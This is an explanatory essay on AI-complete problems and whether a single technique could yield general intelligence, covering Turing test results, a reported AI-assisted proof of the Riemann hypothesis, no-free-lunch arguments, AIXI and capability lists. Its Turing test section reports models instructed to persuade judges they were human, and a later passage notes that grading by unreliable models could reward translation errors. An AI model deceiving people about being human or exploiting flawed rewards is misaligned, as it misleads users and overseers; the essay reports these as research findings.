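Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem was the Turing test, and language models have passed a short version of it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each played eight rounds, as either the judge or the human contestant. A round lasted up to five minutes and typically contained eight messages. The researchers analyzed 1,023 rounds.

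Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. In some rounds they also gave it a persona: a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the judge took the machine for the person.

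| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, the machine would win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more often than that in both groups, so judges found it more convincing than the real people. Without the persona, its success rate halved. Undergraduates could then usually identify it, while the Prolific judges did not do significantly better than guessing.

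Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. This isn't fully convincing, since a machine with the right style can beat a person who writes stiffly if judges go by style. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, and they most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdict. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

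In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen also instructed the model to be modest about its knowledge. Yampolskiy's proof requires a contestant who knows as much as the best of humanity, but GPT-4.5 did best while playing a teenager who knew rather little. It passed what Jones and Bergen describe as a test of seeming human, while the proof concerns a much harder test.

### Programming and the Riemann hypothesis

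Yampolskiy thought programming was at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). But contest problems state what the program must do, whereas Yampolskiy's definition includes unwritten requirements, which are common in everyday software work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

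Mathematics has produced the most striking success so far. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

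This ability clearly extends to some kinds of programming, since a Lean proof is a kind of program. It is less clear what other abilities came with it. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that in the same month Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, all of which people can solve, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's strongest generally available model, though Alpöge may have used a different one.

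One likely reason for the unevenness is that a computer can check a proof or a contest program, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. They have no equally good check for translation. When Zouhar and colleagues asked six language models to grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations without the rules, average grades ranged from 72 to 95 out of 100, although most of the translations contained the error the text was designed to expose. Training a translator on such grades could reward it for those errors.

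### Did solving one task solve the others?

So far, solving one of these tasks has not meant solving the rest. Systems passed 90 percent on Winograd schemas in 2019, when they were nowhere near passing the Turing test. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test became public in March 2025, and two months later the best agents were still far worse than people at CAPTCHAs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on difficult translations but solved only 24 percent of the harder CAPTCHAs.

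Machines still make mistakes on all of these tasks, but people do too, so a defender of the claim would need more than those mistakes to argue that the tasks remain unsolved. Bar-Hillel's standard was the qualified human translator, and in 2025 machine translations did better than professional ones in most of the language pairs that annotators judged. If that doesn't count as solving translation, it is unclear what would, other than perfect translation.

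The formal version of the claim is harder to test because it allows a program to convert each CAPTCHA into a text for the translator. Nobody has written such a program, so we can't refute this version from the record. The record does show that a very good translator alone helps little with CAPTCHAs.

Timothy Chow's version, in which the *methods* for solving one AI-complete problem carry over to the others, has held up better. His example of a task that really requires intelligence was producing original mathematics. The systems that now do this belong to the same broad family as those that translate, choose word senses and write programs, and most entrants in the 2025 translation competition built on language models. The methods have carried over to a large extent, though not the level of ability.

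### What the successes could mean

A machine's success at a supposedly AI-complete task has at least three possible explanations. The benchmark may have tested only a narrow version of the task. The task may never have needed general intelligence. Or the systems that solved it may have become fairly general. The explanation may differ from task to task, and researchers have several ways to tell which one applies.

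If a benchmark was too narrow, scores should fall when someone changes the test items without making them harder. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) summarizes several such experiments. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues found that changing a name in a reasoning problem from "Linda" to "Bob" could make a model fail, although the logic was the same. Wu and colleagues changed the usual assumptions behind tasks such as arithmetic and chess while trying to keep the difficulty constant, and scores dropped. The models tested are now more than two years old, so these results don't show how current models would do, but the method is still sound.

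Such changes need care, because they can also make an item easier. The *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), a version of a larger collection of Winograd-style problems, reports that a sentence about something that "made her full" had to be rephrased because the grammar of a literal translation would have given away the answer. The best check is to give the altered items to people as well. If people's scores stay about the same while a machine's fall sharply, the machine was probably relying on something other than what the test was meant to measure.

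If a task never needed general intelligence, a small system that can do nothing else should be able to perform it, including on new variants. Word-sense disambiguation comes close to meeting this condition. Philippov and colleagues trained a specialized model with 298 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scores 90.5 percent on their corrected test. However, its training answers came from a much larger language model, so although a small model can perform the task, a general system may have been useful for learning it.

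If the systems have become fairly general, a single model should handle altered items and unrelated tasks without special training for each. Translation fits this explanation best, since the winner in 2025 was a general-purpose model and the test used newly collected documents. The jump from 7 to 90 percent also suggests that models have much of the necessary knowledge but don't always apply it. A useful next experiment would be to warn a model that each text contains a trap without saying what it is. If the model then found most of the traps, its main weakness would be inattention; otherwise, it had been relying on the rules for understanding it lacked.

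The existing evidence does not show whether models pass the Turing test because they are general or because the test is a narrow benchmark. Jones and Bergen suggest making the test more demanding with longer conversations, judges with expertise in AI and rewards for correct verdicts. If a model still passed under those conditions, with judges asking about whatever they knew best, that would be much stronger evidence of generality than passing after eight messages of small talk.

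## Can a single technique be enough?

People who call a problem AI-complete usually mean that no special-purpose technique will solve it. It is easy to slide from there to the stronger claim that no *single* technique will, but one technique can serve many purposes. Whether one is enough depends on which part of an AI system the word refers to:

- The training objective is what the training rewards, such as predicting the next word correctly.
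- The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the system so that it meets the objective better.
- The architecture is the layout of the network whose numbers the algorithm adjusts.
- The whole system is everything that runs when someone uses it, including any other programs it calls on.

Whether one technique is enough can depend on whether "technique" means a learning algorithm or a trained network. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used the same algorithm and the same objective, winning, for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). But its developers trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had learned Go couldn't play chess.

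### The argument for many methods

The argument against a single technique has three premises:

1. A task such as translating a novel draws on several abilities.
2. Each ability has a different method that suits it best.
3. No one method is good enough at all of them.

René Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could cope with life as people do. Reason can deal with any situation, he wrote, but a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and it could not have enough of them for every situation.

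Given the example of the toy box in the playpen, few people would dispute the first premise. The third premise doesn't follow from the second, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a cook may have one knife that is best for bread and another that is best for fish, but still do both jobs well enough with just one of them.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to believe both premises while building a robot, as Singh recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003). In the late 1960s, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT connected a computer to a television camera and a mechanical hand, and programmed it to copy structures made of children's blocks. This took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which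 objects it was likely to see. Minsky recalled that "no single method ever worked well by itself".

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this experience into a theory that the human mind consists of many simple processes called agents, each with a narrow job. One kind of agent, the K-line, switches on a set of other agents that worked well together before, so that a person who meets a similar problem can start from the old arrangement. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky credited human intelligence to the variety of methods people have, and not to "any single, perfect principle". People have several ways of reaching each goal and can switch when one fails, which is why most of them avoid serious accidents in everyday tasks such as eating with a fork.

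The robot is good evidence about hand-written methods but weaker evidence about learning, because a single learning algorithm can produce a network that uses both the image and knowledge of likely objects. People acquire much of the diversity on Minsky's own list, such as language, culture and alternative ways of doing things. A mind could therefore contain thousands of mechanisms produced by far fewer methods. The theory is largely untested as a design for a machine. Singh found that by 2003 few people had tried to implement much of it.

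### Specialists and generalists

A newer form of the argument allows for learning and starts from limited resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Tasks can also interfere with one another in training when they require opposite changes to the same numbers in a network. The paper's main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose training and architecture served only that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

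Goldfeder and colleagues don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. We call him good at chess because other people are worse. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

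This dispute makes little difference for AI-complete problems, since the standard is human performance. A machine that played chess only as well as Carlsen would meet it. The argument from resources supports the second premise well, because a specialist will probably be best at its own task when resources are equal. But it does not show that a generalist can't be good enough.

In practice, specialized and general models seldom have equal resources. On the corrected word-sense test, the best general language model scored about five points higher than the small specialized model, though it used far more resources. A general model can attract more investment because it has more uses, and what it learns from one task may help with another. Models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others.

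*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), a forum post, describes a toy model in which specialists are more powerful than a generalist that takes the same effort to build. Each system has separate scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, and its power is the product of the three. If systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system provides the most power for the effort. Combining specialists may not help. If joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) produces only (21, 21, 5), the combination has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for specialists depends on whether they can work together. One commenter pointed out that humans took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced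 any species specialized for them.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system that folded both proteins and laundry might match the specialists if it contained specialists of its own. Many large networks have a design of this kind, called a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of the input to only a few of several groups of numbers, the "experts". Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of such designs as an admission that uniform networks have limits. But the router and the experts learn together from one objective, and nobody decides in advance what each expert will do, so a single learning algorithm produces whatever specialists the network contains.

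They propose replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would need specialized skills but a very general ability to acquire them. They doubt that one architecture could provide that ability, and recommend combining several kinds of model.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

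Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. According to the theorem, every learning algorithm does equally well on average across all possible problems of a given type.

Suppose a program has to learn a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every string of three bits. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The program has been given the answers for five strings and has to guess the other three.

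| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 110 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

So far the answer has always matched the first bit, so the sensible guesses are 0, 1, 1. But all eight ways to fill in the three blanks fit the known answers. One way makes all three guesses right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. That is 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct guesses over eight cases, an average of 1.5. Guessing 1, 0, 0 or tossing a coin would also average 1.5. The count is the same whatever the first five answers were, so 1.5 is the average over all 256 rules.

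*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general result that the expected share of errors on unseen cases is (|*Y*| − 1)/|*Y*|, where |*Y*| is the number of possible answers. This is 1/2 with two answers and 25/26 for recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet.

The theorem depends on treating all rules as equally likely. In that case, examples provide no evidence, and after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be just as likely to be green as blue. Lattimore and Hutter instead give simple rules more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million 1s has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses probably needs about a million bits.

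Nearly all strings resemble random coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues quote a bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) which implies that at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody could learn to predict. Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the answers in several real datasets, which would be practically impossible if those answers were random.

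They also found that networks favor simple patterns well outside the tasks they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and trained small image-recognition networks on the images. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, they gave the language model GPT-3 sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula became more complex. Even untrained networks with random weights were more likely to produce simple sequences.

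A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm does better than chance when simple problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak". Much depends on which examples the program is given. Suppose the right answer for each of the 16 four-bit strings is its first bit, and the program is given only the eight strings that begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the program were given a random half of the strings instead, it would very likely find the right rule.

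The no-free-lunch theorem is a poor argument for using many methods. It applies to every learner, including a committee of a thousand specialists with a rule for choosing among them, which would also average 1.5. If real problems have enough in common for the committee to choose well, a program can make the choice. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if one picked the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, there would be a more than 99 percent probability that the winner's measured error rate was within 3.4 percentage points of its true one.

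### One formula for every environment

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff made the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction. It gives a string *x* the weight

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. To predict the next bit, one compares the weight of *x* followed by 0 with the weight of *x* followed by 1.

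Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that receives an observation and a reward after each action. At step *k* it takes the action

*a*ₖ = arg max over *a*ₖ of Σ over *o*ₖ*r*ₖ of … max over *a*ₘ of Σ over *o*ₘ*r*ₘ of (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *W*,

where

*W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) over all programs *q* with *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

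Here *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward at each step, *m* is the last step, and *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about how the environment works. *W* adds up the weights of the hypotheses that would produce a given series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. This series must include everything that has happened so far. The expression in parentheses is the total reward still to come. Each Σ outside *W* averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" selects the best action in response. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. After taking one action, AIXI receives the next observation and reward and repeats the calculation.

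No computer can carry this out. Calculating *W* requires knowing which programs produce the right series, but some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Turing's 1936 result means that no general method can identify them. Even if one ignored programs that are too long or too slow, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. The choice of *U* also affects the length of every program, which can make a large difference when there is little data.

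AIXI shows that a single method for all computable environments is logically possible. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine with limited time can do, because such a machine needs shortcuts, and the best shortcut may differ from task to task. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that every computable version of AIXI performs badly, and as of 2014, attempts to approximate AIXI had had little success.

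### The Bitter Lesson

The practical case for general methods comes from the history of AI. According to the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), methods that exploit computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that exploit human knowledge. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, the same thing happened in Go, with a larger contribution from learning. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

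Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it complicates the program and doesn't improve when computers do. He recommends building in only methods that can discover things for themselves.

Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, so even the best-known argument for general methods does not reduce them to one. AIXI also uses both, learning by weighting hypotheses and searching by comparing possible actions. Sutton's examples still involve human design. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. His essay also leaves out general methods that used a great deal of computing and still failed, so its examples are subject to selection bias.

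Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but distinguish knowing a field from specializing in it. As computing power grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This is consistent with Sutton's account, in which the winning chess program played only chess. Despite the success of language models, Sutton has criticized them for not learning from experience after training ends.

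### Is reward enough?

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the boldest argument for a single objective. It hypothesizes that maximizing one reward can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, collect and bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters. Even a machine that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, or set up a company.

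Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which received a reward in Go only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It still learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had studied as separate problems, and it combined them, which those researchers had found very difficult.

If maximizing reward in an environment requires an ability, a perfect reward-maximizer will have that ability, almost by definition. Building a system that comes close is harder. Silver and colleagues don't specify a method, and they allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. They conjecture that trial-and-error learning in a rich environment will be enough, but they don't guarantee how much experience it would take. Even with a single objective, such a system might need many algorithms.

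Other researchers deny that a single number is enough. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents usually have several goals and that adding up the scores for them loses information. Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleanliness and safety. If cleanliness has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced option, though many people would prefer it.

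This is an argument against weighted sums more than against single numbers, since a reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select the balanced option. Vamplew and colleagues' argument is stronger when priorities are strict. If any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh any gain in cleanliness, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the preference. They also observe that a robot can adjust almost immediately to a change in its owner's priorities if it learns about the two goals separately.

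Animals seem to work this way, with separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Yet Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution, which produced these drives, optimizes only for reproductive fitness. Silver and colleagues would expect roughly this result, in which a single objective produces creatures with several objectives of their own.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis more broadly, denying that reward explains language, perception or knowledge. He traces the idea to economists' picture of people as calculators of their own interest, and thinks it overlaps with radical behaviorism, a school of psychology that explained behavior through reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their view from behaviorism, because their agents can build up and use an internal state. The idea's origins also don't show whether it is true.

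Language models are a more direct test. Silver and colleagues argued that prediction alone can't be enough because it gives no principle for choosing actions, and that imitation of human data may never go beyond what people already do. Developers have since added reinforcement learning to models that began by predicting text. They have kept the prediction stage because a network that started reinforcement learning from random weights would almost never produce a correct proof by luck, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

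### What researchers expect from scaling

Another argument for a single technique is that the present one only needs to be scaled up, with larger networks, more data and more computing power but much the same basic method. Scaling does bring some improvements. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, for example, larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias toward simple sequences than smaller ones did.

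Many researchers doubted that this would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The report's 24 expert panelists saw gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, memory and causal reasoning.

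Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76 percent may not represent all 475. The result is also old for this field, since the report came out in March 2025, about 20 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question was about scaling up current approaches in general, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a single new technique to succeed.

In AAAI's survey, a question about reasoning is more relevant to the number of techniques needed. A little over 55 percent of respondents chose that topic, and in 61.8 percent of the answers, the minimum share of symbolic methods needed for human-level reasoning was half or more. Symbolic methods work with explicit statements and rules, as in formal logic. Only 37.4 percent thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. A symbolic share is hard to measure. When a neural network writes a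 proof and Lean, a symbolic program, checks it, one could call the combination half symbolic because it has two parts, or almost entirely neural because the network found the proof.

### The parts of a current system

The most capable AI systems of 2026 combine several things that one might call techniques.

| Part | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Teaches the network to predict a very large body of data | The network's numbers |
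| Reinforcement learning | Makes outputs that earn rewards more likely, using human ratings or automatic checks | The network's numbers |
| Reasoning at length | Lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers | The text the model is working from |
| Tools | Let the model use a search engine, a calculator or a proof checker | The text the model is working from, and sometimes files or other programs |
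| Stored notes | Let the model save text and reread it in a later session | The saved text |

Such a system has at least two training objectives, prediction and reward, and the reward itself may combine several kinds of feedback. It comes much closer to having one learning algorithm, because both stages of training typically use gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the result, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve it.

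Most of these systems also rely on one family of architectures, the transformer, which processes each piece of the input by drawing on the others. Goldblum and colleagues show how transformers took over language, vision and other tasks that once had their own architectures. They also point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computing for each input, so it can't carry out some simple procedures. They suggested giving future models a variable amount of computing and an external memory. Models now have versions of both, because they do more computing when they write out more reasoning steps, and they can store notes.

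The single-technique description fits tools worst, since people wrote many of them by hand for one purpose. Tools can make up for a serious weakness in models that produce their output piece by piece. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's argument that errors accumulate in such output. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a proof of 17 million lines with one error per million lines, this is about one in 24 million. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Lean identifies the step that failed, so a model can try again, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not depend on getting every line right the first time.

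The whole system therefore combines several techniques and looks a little like Minsky's society. But Minsky thought most agents would be too simple to understand one another's languages, and a similar concern in the 2014 forum post was that very different specialists might not combine well. Language models have made this less of a problem, because most tools can take instructions and return results as text. One network selects which tool to use and processes its output.

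Researchers can test how far the system depends on its tools by taking them away one at a time. Without a calculator, a model can still do long multiplication step by step, as a person can, but it takes longer. Without Lean, it would have to check 17 million lines by reading them.

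## Lists of the capabilities general intelligence would need

A system can combine many techniques and still lack an ability it needs, so several groups of researchers have tried to list every ability a generally intelligent machine would need. Their lists overlap a good deal but also differ, partly because some researchers started from computer models of the mind and others from intelligence tests or laboratory psychology.

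### Where the lists came from

In 2010, John Laird and Robert Wray published 12 requirements for a cognitive architecture, a program that provides an artificial mind's permanent framework, such as its memory and its way of choosing actions. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted the requirements with small changes, along with eight features that a test of AGI should have, such as unfamiliar tasks and other agents whose actions matter. They offered the list as a convenient starting point and expected each school of AGI research to write a slightly different one. One co-author, Stuart Shapiro, had earlier named whole areas of research as AI-complete.

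Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They break this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different mental tests and working out which results correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues turned it into ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI with all 100 points would count as AGI.

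The newest list comes from Google DeepMind. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) drew on a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients. They name eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which use the others together. They propose giving an AI and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then reporting the share of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. So far they have illustrated the method only with hypothetical AI systems.

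| Capability | Adams and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, within memory |
| Reasoning and planning | Yes, as "deliberation" | Yes | Yes |
| Learning that lasts | Yes | Yes, as long-term memory storage | Yes, as learning and memory |
| Sight and hearing | Only knowledge tied to a particular sense | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding other minds | No, but tests should involve other agents | Yes, within reasoning | Yes, within social cognition |
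| Knowledge of one's own thinking | Yes | No | Yes, as metacognition |
| Attention | No | Only as part of other domains | Yes |
| Speed | No | Yes | Measured, but not as a faculty |
| A symbol system | Yes | No | No |
| Control of a body | No | No | Yes, within generation |

Many of the differences reflect where each list came from. Researchers who build cognitive architectures often think a mind must store symbols and combine them by rules, so their lists require a symbol system. Intelligence tests often have time limits, and the theory based on them includes speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they leave symbols out because they want to describe what a system can do, not how.

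### Four capabilities that are easy to miss

None of the lists has an entry called transfer, the effect of learning one task on another. The closest requirement in Adams and colleagues' list is that no one should have to reprogram the agent for new tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test systems on unfamiliar puzzles, and Burnell and colleagues include reasoning by analogy. To tell whether solving an unfamiliar puzzle shows transfer, one would also have to know how the system would have done without its earlier training.

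The 12 requirements do not include causal inference. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some of it under common sense, with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A system could answer that question because it had read about broken bottles. Burnell and colleagues name causal problem solving, but only as one of four kinds of commonsense problem solving.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. They ask which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, but don't test whether a system can close it. Burnell and colleagues mention control of a body or robot only in a single line of a long appendix.

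The lists disagree most about self-modification. Laird and Wray required an agent to keep a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues reworded this to let an agent change its structure, even dramatically, as long as it makes the changes itself. Hendrycks and colleagues put an AI that could do all AI research alone in a separate category, "Recursive AI", which might arrive before or after AGI. The nearest ability in Burnell and colleagues' list is noticing that a strategy is failing and choosing another, which doesn't require a system to alter its own program.

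### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Only Hendrycks and colleagues have scored real systems on their whole list.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out rules from examples or feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
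| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly inventing facts |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, among others |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and speech sounds, among others |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing because it couldn't process images or sound. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience, stayed at zero. The totals are inexact because people grade the systems by judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could reach different totals. The totals also depend on the choice to use equal weights.

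The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. Only progress in domains still below that level can raise the total score.

No comparable scores seem to exist for later models. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The next month, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. It found that neither man had named a definition or a test, that no definition or test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several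 of the relevant abilities.

### A sum or a weakest part?

GPT-5's total of 57 is the sum of its ten ability scores (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Multiplying them instead would give zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. Whether adding or multiplying is better depends on how the task uses the abilities.

A pub quiz score is a sum, so a team that knows no geography can make up the lost points by being very good at history. Delivering a parcel, however, requires every step to succeed. Suppose an assistant has to hear an address on Monday, remember it, and write it on a label on Friday. If the chances of managing these steps are 0.9, 0 and 1, and the steps are independent, the chance that the parcel arrives is 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 0, and better hearing would not raise it.

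Many tasks fall between the two because one ability can stand in for another. The assistant could write the address down on Monday and look it up on Friday. Current AI systems do much the same when they save notes, reread a long record of earlier work or search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They admit that including tools can undermine a test, since a system that looks up a historical date has not shown that it remembers the date.

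A system can therefore get a zero for memory from one examiner and a respectable score from another. People also use notebooks and calendars, which is a reason to test the whole system. But a person who relied on them for everything would work very slowly. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same aids and count the time each takes.

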